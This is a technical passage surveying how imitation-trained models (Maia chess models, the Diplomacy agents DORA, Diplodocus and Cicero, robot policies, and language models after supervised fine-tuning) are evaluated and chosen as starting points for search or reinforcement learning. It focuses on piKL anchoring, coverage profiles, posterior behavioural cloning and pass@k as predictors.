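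Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which improved its accuracy substantially. A player needs almost none of this history to find the best move, but it helps predict what a person will play, because that person may be following a plan. In Diplomacy, a fuller record of recent play also made the network a better predictor, although it won fewer games.

No model can get close to 100% accuracy in predicting human moves, because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for missing this variability. Suppose players of some rating choose one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives the first move a 99% probability has the same top-1 accuracy as a model that gives it 60%. But if both models sample moves from their probabilities, only the second plays the first move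 as often as those players do.

Human players also make more mistakes when they are short of time, and Maia-3 receives no information about the clock. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) added clock information to a model with the same basic architecture. On positions chosen by Maia-3's rules, their model was slightly more accurate than Maia-3, at 57.88% to 57.46%. On a full sample that included very fast games and time trouble, the accuracies were 56.79% and 55.45%. The difference grew to 4.9 points when the player had less than 5% of their starting time left, and most of it disappeared when they replaced the clock information with that from a random position.

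The next comparison was between two smaller models, one with the clock and one without, on positions where a real player was in time trouble. People blundered 11.6% of the time, the model with the clock 11.4% and the model without it 9.5%. The model that predicted people better therefore played worse chess in these positions, as intended, and a team choosing by winrate could easily have picked the wrong one.

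### Strong among copies, weak among people

Copying people matters less in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the game is balanced, its equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent. A program that finds this strategy through self-play can ignore how people usually play.

That guarantee disappears in games with more than two players or some need to cooperate. Driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. A program that learned to drive among copies of itself might settle on the left, and would then cause accidents in France, where people drive on the right. Diplomacy players have similar conventions about whom to support and how to signal peace.

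DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy agent, shows how large the effect can be. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports that it was superhuman in a two-player version with the same map and rules. In the seven-player game, it dominated when most of the players were copies of it, but struggled when most were agents trained on human data. DORA's most probable order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time in tests reported in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021).

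### Human candidates in the Diplomacy loop

In their main runs, Anthony and colleagues drew eight of the operator's 16 candidates from the original human-imitation network and eight from more recent play. They also ran versions that drew candidates from only one of these sources. The table gives average percentage scores for iterated best response, accurate to within half a point. The "trained agents" are the final agents from all 15 variants of the loop.

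| Source of candidates | Alone against six DipNets | One DipNet against six copies | Alone against six trained agents | One trained agent against six copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest network only | 14.3 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 7.5 |
| Half latest, half human imitation | 20.7 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 9.8 |
| Human imitation only | 24.7 | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

When candidates came only from the latest network, many rounds of training produced an agent that did no better than parity against six DipNets. Replacing half the candidates with human-style ones added 6.4 points. Against six trained agents, the same change added only 0.4 points, within the margin of error. The change also made the agent weaker when it filled six seats, as a lone trained agent then scored 9.8% against it instead of 7.5%. One of the fictitious-play versions also gained far more against DipNet, where it rose from 13.2% to 19.4%, than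 against the trained agents, where it rose from 17.4% to 17.6%.

The team suggested that human candidates keep the agent's style close to DipNet's, so it can still play in a group of DipNets. The scores against the trained agents support this. If human candidates mainly helped the loop discover stronger moves, those scores should have risen too. But using only human candidates gave the best score against DipNet and by far the worst against the trained agents. However, DipNet is only a stand-in for people, and no humans played in these matches.

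The starting model also matters long after the first round because it keeps supplying candidates. If the human-imitation network gives a turn a probability of 10%, eight draws will include it 57% of the time in every round, however far the latest network has moved away from it. When all candidates come from the latest network, a turn that this network has stopped proposing can return only by chance.

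A network that predicts people better supplies more human-like candidate moves throughout the run, so its accuracy remains useful after the first round. The team did not make this argument for the more accurate architecture, and half a point of accuracy may make little difference.

### piKL: a price for departing from human play

Human candidates limit what the operator can consider, but they don't affect how it chooses among them. Jacob, Wu and colleagues, most of them at the company Meta, put human play into the choice itself. In their method, piKL, each player i tries to maximise

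Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

- uᵢ is the player's expected value when they follow policy πᵢ and the others follow π₋ᵢ.
- τᵢ is the anchor, a fixed policy trained to imitate people.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ πᵢ(a) log[πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player favours moves that people rarely make.
- λ sets the price of departing from the anchor.

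If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the expected value of move a. Suppose people play a natural-looking move 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, and the better one is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the policy chooses the better move about 15% of the time, so it still looks human. With λ = 0.01, this rises to 94%, and with λ = 0.001 it is practically 100%. But if the better move is worth only 0.002 more, a policy with λ = 0.001 still prefers the natural one, by 55% to 45%. A small λ therefore lets human habits decide between moves of nearly equal value and has little influence on the rest.

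In Diplomacy, the other players' policies are not fixed, so the algorithm repeatedly adjusts each player's policy in response to the others and averages the results. Jacob and colleagues proved that the average policy's divergence from the anchor eventually falls to at most a constant divided by λ. They also proved that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approximate an equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as λ decreases.

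Accuracy was measured on 226 held-out human games, and strength in games against six copies of the imitation network. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat ordinary search, which has no anchor, by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a pool of mixed opponents, it scored 32.9% and the best version without an anchor scored 31.3% (each ±0.7 points). piKL is therefore only slightly stronger than ordinary search, but it plays more like people without losing strength.

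In chess and Go, search even improved on the imitators' accuracy. As in AlphaGo, a network trained on human moves guided the tree search by giving a bonus to the moves it favoured. The multiplier c in that bonus acts much like λ, so a large c keeps the search close to human play. The table shows the percentage of human moves predicted after 50 simulations per move.

| Whose moves | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
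|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Most of these settings raised both accuracy and winrate, and some predicted people better than the network alone while beating it in more than 90% of games. This is probably because people think ahead before moving and the network alone does not. Search helped most with the strongest chess players, who presumably calculate more. The original Maia for players rated 1900 was hundreds of Elo weaker than the people it imitated, so some extra strength made it more like them.

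### Keeping the anchor during training

Jacob and colleagues used piKL only to choose moves during play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a version of it in training. On each turn of self-play, the program computes piKL policies for all seven players, and the policy and value networks learn from the results. The anchor never changes, which keeps the agents from drifting away from human conventions.

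They also replaced the single λ with several. In each round of the calculation, every player draws a value of λ from a set that represents the mix of people the agent might meet, some of whom play close to habit while others choose more carefully. When the finished agent plays, it predicts the other players' moves with values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but normally chooses its own with 0.0001, so it can expect human-like play from others without having to imitate it.

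Bakhtin and colleagues compared their Diplodocus agents with others that used human data less or not at all. All the agents in this table had the same network architecture, and each played in a pool of mixed opponents. The standard error of each score is about one point.

| Agent | Human data during self-play training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13 |
| DNVI | Starting weights only | 15 |
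| DNVI-NPU | Human-imitation network proposes the moves throughout | 20 |
| Diplodocus-High | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Fixed anchor, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29 |

Starting from human weights brought little or no benefit by itself. Scores rose more when human play remained part of training, as it did in the DeepMind team's main runs. The agents also differed in how they searched during play, so the table does not isolate the effect of training. In a separate comparison where every agent used the same search, DNVI and DORA still did much worse than Diplodocus-High against six human-like opponents. Their accuracy in predicting human moves fell during training, while Diplodocus-High's stayed high.

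Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. In each game, six people played against one program without knowing which player it was. Each of four agents played 50 games. Diplodocus-High's average score was 27% and Diplodocus-Low's was 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. They ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13%, slightly below an equal one-seventh share, and ranked 32nd. An agent trained to exploit the human-imitation network averaged 23% and ranked sixth. The researchers acknowledged that the margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people or the sixth-placed agent. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

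The same approach works when all players share one goal. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies it to the cooperative card game Hanabi and also keeps the human anchor fixed to prevent drift.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues extended the method to Diplomacy with negotiation. Their agent, Cicero, combines a language model with piKL planning and a value network from anchored self-play. Its anchor depends on the conversation, so if England promises to leave the Channel, Cicero predicts that move with higher probability. The planner also considers whether England would gain by breaking the promise. For its own move, Cicero maximises the expected value plus λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003, a weaker pull than it uses to predict others. At that setting, it prefers a move people play 1% of the time to one they play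 60% of the time if the rare move is worth at least 1.2 percentage points more. In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

### Mistakes in the anchor

An anchor that fits human play also reproduces human mistakes. One Diplomacy network, for example, learned from abandoned games to hold every unit. If such an anchor gives 95% probability to holding everything and 1% to a good attack, piKL makes the attack as likely as holding only when the attack is worth λ log 95 more. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.46, almost half the score for winning the game. With λ = 0.0001, it is less than 0.0005. The larger λ is right for predicting a player who has left, but using it to choose one's own move would lead to very bad moves.

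This is why Diplodocus and Cicero use a smaller λ for themselves than for others. But a smaller λ doesn't help with moves that the planner never considers. Diplodocus considers at most 30 turns per player on each move, and the formula gives zero probability to any move the anchor rules out. A similar restriction may have hurt the agent trained with only human candidates in the DeepMind loop when it faced stronger opponents.

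Imitation networks also make mistakes that few people would. Bakhtin and colleagues found these mistakes especially harmful in positions that a player can defend forever, but only with accurate orders every turn. If an imitator makes a mistake on 3% of turns, it has only a 54% chance of holding the position for 20 turns, and a value network trained on such games will underrate the position. Self-play with piKL reduces the problem because the players avoid the worst blunders while otherwise staying close to human play.

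A more accurate network still copies the mistakes that people make. The better it predicts that an absent player will hold, the more strongly it pulls an anchored agent towards holding. Removing abandoned games from the training data would weaken that pull but make the network worse at predicting real opponents who leave.

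## What must an imitator contain for later training to improve it?

An operator that chooses among sampled actions can't choose an action that the policy does not sample. Better value estimates can't solve this, because the operator never evaluates the missing action. A starting model therefore has to give good actions enough probability to be sampled, and neither its accuracy nor its winrate measures this directly.

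### The chance of drawing a good move

If a policy gives a good move probability p, the chance that k independent draws include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With the Diplomacy operator's 16 draws, the chance of including a turn is 56% if the turn has a probability of 5% and 15% if it has a probability of 1%. With only the eight draws from the human-imitation network, the chances are 34% and 8%. Including the turn 95% of the time would take 59 draws at 5% and 299 at 1%.

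A more accurate policy can be less likely to produce the good move in several samples. Suppose the recorded move is the good one in each of 100 test positions. Network A gives that move a 90% probability in 60 positions and 1% in the other 40, where it favours another move. Network B gives it 60% in 55 positions and 10% in the other 45, where it also favours another move. A is more accurate, at 60% to 55%, but 16 samples from A include the good move only 66% of the time on average, compared with 92% for B.

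The sampling temperature matters too. If a network gives three moves probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the third move's probability to about 7% and the chance of finding it in 16 draws from 15% to 71%, without changing top-1 accuracy. In Diplomacy, a higher temperature also spreads probability over thousands of bad turns, so it can't replace a network that gives sensible rare turns more probability than bad ones.

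A loop can recover a good move much more easily from a low probability than from zero. In an idealised loop, the operator chooses the good move whenever it finds it, and the next network copies those choices exactly. A good move that starts at 1% probability rises to 15% after one round and 92% after two. One that starts at 0.1% needs three rounds to pass 90%, and one that starts at zero never appears. Real loops are slower because value estimates are noisy and a move the operator rarely finds provides few training examples.

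### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory of this requirement for language models. Let π be the distribution that produced the training data, π̂ the trained model, x a prompt and y a complete response. In Diplomacy, x would be a position and y a whole turn. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = Pr[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where y is drawn from π. It is the share of the original responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower values are better.

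Suppose experts in some position choose one turn 70% of the time, another 25% and a third 5%, while a network gives them probabilities of 94%, 5.9% and 0.1%. The network then chooses the second turn about four times less often than experts do, and the third 50 times less often. The profile is therefore 30% at N = 2 (both turns count), 5% at N = 10 (only the third counts) and zero at N = 100.

The profile determines how well best-of-N sampling can work. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, much as the Diplomacy operator keeps the candidate with the highest estimated value. With rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues proved that if Cov_M is at most one half, then 2M log(1/ε) draws are enough to bring the expected reward within

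Cov_M + ε

of what the original policy earns. With 16 draws, one can take M = 2 and ε = 0.018.

They also proved that, for any N, there is a task on which the best of N draws falls short of the original policy by at least half of Cov_2N. One such task rewards only the responses that the model makes at least 2N times too rare. If the original policy produces these with probability q, each draw from the model succeeds with probability at most q/(2N), so N draws succeed with probability at most q/2. An operator with 16 draws can therefore match the experts if the model makes few of their turns more than twice too rare, but on some tasks it cannot if the model makes many of them more than 32 times too rare. Both results assume that the operator sees the true reward, which the Diplomacy team's value network only estimated.

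### What log loss guarantees

Log loss is related to coverage through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that piKL uses, here the average of log[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x)] over responses from π. It equals the expected log loss minus a constant that depends only on the data, so both rank models in the same order. The coverage profile describes how often the same logarithm is large. For N above e, about 2.72,

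Cov_N ≤ D(π ‖ π̂) / log(N/e).

Low log loss therefore guarantees some coverage, but the guarantee is weak for long responses. If a language model's divergence is 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word), a 1,000-token response has a total divergence of 10. The bound falls to 10% only when N reaches about 10⁴⁴.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since a few responses that the model almost never produces can dominate the average. For example, if there are two possible responses and one occurs 1% of the time, a set of 50 training examples lacks the rare response 61% of the time. A model that fits such a set exactly gives the rare response zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 1% because the model misses only that response. With two possible responses and n examples, the profile is at most about log(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ.

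Chen and colleagues extended this result to much richer models, if one of the available models matches the data distribution. Their bound on coverage does not depend explicitly on response length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. They also trained small networks to write paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At the end of training, the divergence increased in proportion to path length, while coverage was about the same for all three lengths. A small share of the graphs were too hard to learn from the available examples. Each hard graph can add more to the divergence as paths get longer, but it counts at most once in the coverage profile.

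### When the loss falls and coverage gets worse

Another of their graph experiments shows that more imitation training can reduce coverage. Each graph had a start, eight layers of four nodes, and a target. In six layers only one node led onwards, and in the other two layers two nodes did, which made four valid paths. The training data contained only one of these paths for each graph. In 90% of the graphs, wherever there was a choice, that path used an even-numbered node in even layers and an odd-numbered node in odd layers. In the other 10%, the rule was reversed. Which rule applied could be calculated from half the graph's nodes, but the calculation was too hard for the network to learn.

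The divergence fell throughout training. Coverage improved until midway, when the network did equally well on both kinds of graph, and then got worse. After that point, the network could lower its average loss by favouring the common rule at the expense of the rare one. With few samples, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well, but with many, coverage predicted it better.

The table shows a simplified version with three invented checkpoints. It uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over all the graphs.

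| Checkpoint | Probability of correct path, common rule | Probability of correct path, rare rule | Log loss | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 25% | 90.0% |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The late checkpoint has the lowest loss and is the best choice if the network gets only one attempt. With eight attempts, the middle checkpoint fails on 0.4% of graphs and the late one on 4.3%.

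In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in a similar task with eight valid paths. Ordinary training gave the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but three variants that stopped training on examples the network already fitted well had substantially higher pass@8. Their method also improved language models that then went through reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models that almost never produced a target behaviour failed to learn it from sparse rewards.

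### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can calculate the coverage profile from recorded games or texts alone, because it depends on the unknown probabilities π(y|x). Chen and colleagues proposed comparing the candidate models with each other instead. For a candidate π₁ and a rival π₂, count the share of held-out examples on which

π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x) ≥ N.

Each candidate is compared with every rival by measuring how often the rival gives the recorded response at least N times as much probability as the candidate does. The candidate's score is the highest of these rates, and the candidate with the lowest score is chosen.

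With N = 3, the late checkpoint in the table gives the correct path 3.6 times the early checkpoint's probability on 90% of the graphs, so the early checkpoint scores 90%. The middle checkpoint gives it five times the late checkpoint's probability on the remaining 10%, so the late checkpoint scores 10%. No other checkpoint gives the correct path three times the middle checkpoint's probability on any graph, so the middle checkpoint scores zero and wins, although the late checkpoint has less than half the middle checkpoint's log loss. In the real experiment, the tournament also picked a checkpoint with better pass@N than the one with the lowest divergence.

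The tournament takes little compute, since each model calculates the probability of every held-out response only once. Its guarantee holds even if no candidate matches the data distribution, but the bound is loose. With N = 100, one version guarantees that the winner's coverage profile at scale 1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of the best candidate's profile at scale 10, 0.1, and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A more complicated version removes the 0.1 by also generating responses from the candidates, but it requires at least one candidate to be fairly close to the data distribution everywhere.

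A tournament can't reveal a gap that all the candidates share. If four architectures all assign almost no probability to an excellent but unusual turn, none of them ranks lower for it.

### Actions that imitation drops

With few demonstrations, such gaps are likely. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, studied this in a simple setting where the imitator counts actions separately in each state. Ordinary behavioural cloning sets each action's probability to its frequency in the demonstrations from that state. If the demonstrator takes an action 2% of the time and the data contain 20 visits to the state, there is a 67% chance that the action never appears in those visits, in which case the imitator never takes it. A neural network rarely gives an action zero probability, but it can give it far too little.

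They say that a policy achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter γ if

π̂(a|s) ≥ γ × π(a|s)

for every state and action, where π is the demonstrator's policy. Finding one of the demonstrator's actions then takes at most about 1/γ times as many samples as it would from the demonstrator. This condition is stricter than a good coverage profile, which can ignore a rare gap.

Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that a cloned policy without this coverage may be impossible to improve using its own attempts. In their proof, a demonstrator chooses between three levers, pulling levers 2 and 3 rarely, say 2% of the time each, and lever 1 the rest of the time. Lever 1 always gives a reward of 0. Either lever 2 or lever 3 always gives a reward of 1, and the other always gives 0. With sixteen demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that neither lever 2 nor lever 3 appears, in which case the cloned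 policy pulls only lever 1. Every attempt then gets a reward of 0 whichever lever is the good one, so no number of attempts can reveal which it is. In the worse of the two cases, any method that learns only from these attempts falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible reward, on average.

This is consistent with the result of Chen and colleagues, in which missing a rare response hardly mattered, because the two theories compare the imitator with different policies. In the lever example, the demonstrator earns only 0.02 on average, so a policy that earns nothing is just 0.02 behind the demonstrator but 1 behind the best policy. A good coverage profile lets best-of-N sampling match the demonstrator, but a team that trains a policy further usually wants to do much better than that, and it may need the rare actions to do so.

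Occasional random actions can help an imitator find actions it is missing, but Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that they can also hurt performance, because the noise affects states where the imitator already acts correctly. Suppose a task needs the right one of two actions at each of 100 steps. An otherwise perfect policy that acts at random 1% of the time errs on 0.5% of steps, so it completes the task only 61% of the time. In their worst case, the policy keeps the performance of ordinary cloning only if the noise shrinks as the data set grows, which makes missing actions very slow to find.

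Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the data leave doubt about what the demonstrator does. It starts from the assumption that every possible demonstrator policy is equally likely, updates on the demonstrations, and averages over the policies that remain plausible. In the counting setting, this gives

π̂(a|s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s) is the number of visits to the state, n(s, a) is how often the demonstrator chose action a there, and A is the number of actions. With four actions and three visits, all with the same choice, each unseen action gets 1/7. After 1,000 such visits, each gets only 1/1,004.

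The proposed policy mixes a small share of this average with ordinary cloning. With a share of 10%, an unseen action gets a probability of about 1.4% after three visits and about 0.01% after 1,000. At 1.4%, the action appears at least once in 16 draws 21% of the time. A mixture of this kind, with some extra smoothing, provably has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. It also covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with γ of roughly 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in the task. No method that keeps this performance guarantee can achieve a γ much larger than 1/A.

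In Diplomacy, 1/A is tiny because a player with three units and 26 possible orders per unit has more than 17,000 possible turns. Adding one to every count would spread the extra probability over mostly useless turns. A practical version would need a way to identify which unseen turns are plausible.

### Results with robots

For robots, whose movements vary continuously, Wagenmaker and colleagues estimated the uncertainty differently. They trained many networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed in each situation. They then added random noise of that size to the demonstrated movements while training the final policy. Where the networks agreed, the policy learned to copy the person almost exactly.

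They tested this in two sets of simulated tasks, Robomimic and Libero, using a form of best-of-N as the improvement method. The robot first made 2,000 attempts, from which a second network learned to estimate the value of each movement. At each step of the test, the policy proposed several movements and the robot made the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in per cent.

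| Task | Ordinary cloning alone | Posterior cloning alone | Ordinary with best-of-N | Uniform noise with best-of-N | Posterior with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0 | 69.7 | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Robomimic Can | 43.1 | 44.7 | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9 | 18.1 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

Before further training, the policies had similar success rates, so a team comparing them would have had little reason to prefer either. After it, posterior cloning was 27 points ahead on Libero, but the gap on Square was within the margin of error. Posterior cloning's advantage over uniform noise was also within the margin of error on all three Robomimic tasks, so the evidence for placing the noise carefully comes mainly from Libero. Uniform noise scored 11 points above ordinary cloning there, which is better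 than the worst-case theory might suggest.

On a real robot arm, policies learned from just ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then had 100 attempts per task to improve. On the corn task, ordinary cloning went from 3 to 5 successes in 20, and posterior cloning from 7 to 13. On a new task, picking up a banana, ordinary cloning went from 2 to 10 and posterior cloning from 4 to 16. Twenty test attempts per task is a small sample, but the combined final scores, 15 of 40 and 29 of 40, are too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation.

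A varied policy might help by collecting more informative attempts or by offering the operator better options to choose from, and a further test on Lift separated these two effects. The success rate was 82.7% when ordinary cloning made the attempts and posterior cloning proposed the movements, but 29.4% when the roles were swapped. The benefit on this task therefore came from the better options, and choosing among them is the part of the process most like choosing among candidate turns in Diplomacy.

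In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) tested posterior cloning on simulated robot tasks. It raised pass@10 but sometimes lowered pass@1, probably because an altered movement no longer suited what the robot saw. During ordinary imitation training, they found, as in the graph experiment, that success with many attempts peaked earlier than success with one. Later checkpoints succeeded more reliably from easy starting positions but stopped succeeding occasionally from hard ones.

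They then compared earlier and final checkpoints that had similar pass@1 but different coverage. From each checkpoint, they collected the same number of attempts, added the successful ones to the training data and trained a new policy. On a needle-threading task, the new policy succeeded 37.1% of the time with attempts from the earlier checkpoint and 32.1% with attempts from the final one. On a mug-tidying task, it succeeded 55.8% and 50.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning also improved the earlier checkpoints more. But when a much earlier checkpoint had better coverage and a lower pass@1, whether it finished ahead of the later one could depend on the task and on how long the later training lasted.

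To avoid running thousands of trials, Sun and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoints using only held-out demonstrations. For each situation, they sampled many movements from the policy and ranked their errors. The smallest errors show whether a good movement is available, and the largest show how bad the policy's poor samples are. They scored each checkpoint on both measures relative to the other checkpoints, then picked the one with the best result on the worse of its two scores. On a real robot pushing a block, this rule picked epoch 46 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). That checkpoint beat the final one by 10 percentage points on pass@1 and 20 on pass@5.

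### Scoring a starting model

Top-1 accuracy, held-out log loss and coverage can each favour a different model. The table adds a third network to A and B from the earlier example. Network C assigns the good move a probability of 25% in every position, and in half of those positions no other move is more probable.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Log loss | Good move in 1 draw | Good move in 16 draws |
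|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **60%** | 1.91 | **54%** | 66% |
| B | 55% | **1.32** | 38% | 92% |
| C | 50% | 1.39 | 25% | **99%** |

A is the best of the three if it has to play without help. C is the best source of candidates for an operator that draws 16 and evaluates them accurately. If the operator evaluates them badly, C's many poor candidates make it more likely to pick a move that only looks good. The right measure therefore depends on how many samples the next stage of training takes and how accurately it evaluates them.

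None of these experiments involved a board game or a choice between architectures for an improvement loop, so applying this theory to the Diplomacy team's choice is an inference. The team reported top-1 accuracy and winrates for the four architectures, but not log loss or the probabilities given to the recorded turns. The chosen network's half-point lead in accuracy could therefore come with better or worse coverage than its rival's. Its tendency to hold every unit is a reason for concern. If it gives that turn a probability of 95%, as in the earlier example, an active turn with half of the remaining probability has only a one-in-three chance of appearing at least once in 16 draws.

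The team could have checked this without playing any games. For each held-out human turn, they could have computed the probability p that the network gives to the complete set of orders. The average of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ over these turns estimates how often 16 draws would include what the person did. The score would be somewhat too strict, because it treats two turns as different even when they differ only in an unimportant order. It would also count people's mistakes as moves to cover, and leave out any turn that no one in the records played.

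## Which scores of a supervised language model predict its results after reinforcement learning?

Teams that train language models face a choice much like the Diplomacy team's. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions, and then improve the model with reinforcement learning. If SFT produces several checkpoints, the team has to choose which one to train with reinforcement learning. The loss on held-out example solutions corresponds to imitation accuracy in Diplomacy. The score on test problems before reinforcement learning corresponds to winrate, and the score afterwards corresponds to the final player's strength.

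Language-model researchers have often given several checkpoints the same reinforcement learning and checked which score from before the training predicted how the checkpoints ranked after it. The Diplomacy team did not run this kind of experiment.

The parallel is inexact because most reinforcement learning for language models uses rewards to adjust the SFT model's weights directly, without training a network to imitate a stronger, slower player. The policy-gradient run that gained so little from the chosen Diplomacy network worked the same way. These experiments are therefore better evidence about which models reinforcement learning can improve than about how much imitation accuracy matters inside a loop.

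### Pass@k and GRPO

Two models can have the same pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, but very different pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half of the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@64 is almost 100%.

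Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so researchers draw a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. If 4 of 256 answers to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 69%.

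The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Each answer then gets an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

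If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In a group of eight answers, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. The result is less than 1% when p is 50%, but 85% when p is 2%. GRPO can therefore turn an answer the model sometimes finds into one it usually gives, but it needs some successes to learn from. This is the main reason to expect pass@k to be a good predictor.

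### Four comparisons on mathematics problems

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested several predictors on mathematics problems, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base on worked solutions (SFT), then trained them using GRPO with 16 answers per problem. Each reinforcement-learning run took up to five days on an eight-GPU machine. They made at least four runs for each SFT recipe, tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the best result. The final score is pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

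They made two kinds of comparison. In one, they took all the SFT examples from a single dataset but varied the number of examples and the number of passes through them (epochs). In the other, they kept the training settings the same and trained each model on a different selection of examples, such as the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

The table gives two measures of how well each early score predicted the final one. The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the models with their actual order. R² measures how well a straight line fitted to some of the models predicts the final scores of the others. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score. Each error is the reported standard error over 100 random splits of the models.

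| What varied | Model | Predictor | Rank correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Llama3-8B | Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.57 ± 0.29 |
| | | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.88 ± 0.09 |
| | | Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| Training settings | Mistral-12B | Pass@1 | 0.78 | 0.29 ± 0.38 |
| | | Held-out loss | 0.90 | 0.79 ± 0.26 |
| | | Pass@64 | 0.92 | 0.57 ± 0.32 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | Pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.58 ± 0.20 |
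| | | Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-12B | Pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.73 ± 0.16 |
| | | Pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

Pass@1 predicted results after reinforcement learning fairly well in all four comparisons, but pass@64 always ranked the models better. Held-out loss was about as good as pass@64 when only the training settings varied, and for Mistral it had the higher R². Averaging the predictions from loss and pass@64 helped for Llama (a rank correlation of 0.97) but not for Mistral (0.90).

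Kang and colleagues did not report held-out loss when comparing models trained on different selections of examples. The selections contain different kinds of solutions, and a model trained on short solutions has a low loss on short solutions partly because they resemble its training data. The losses are therefore not comparable without a common set of held-out solutions that represents every selection. Pass@64 avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the final answers are correct.

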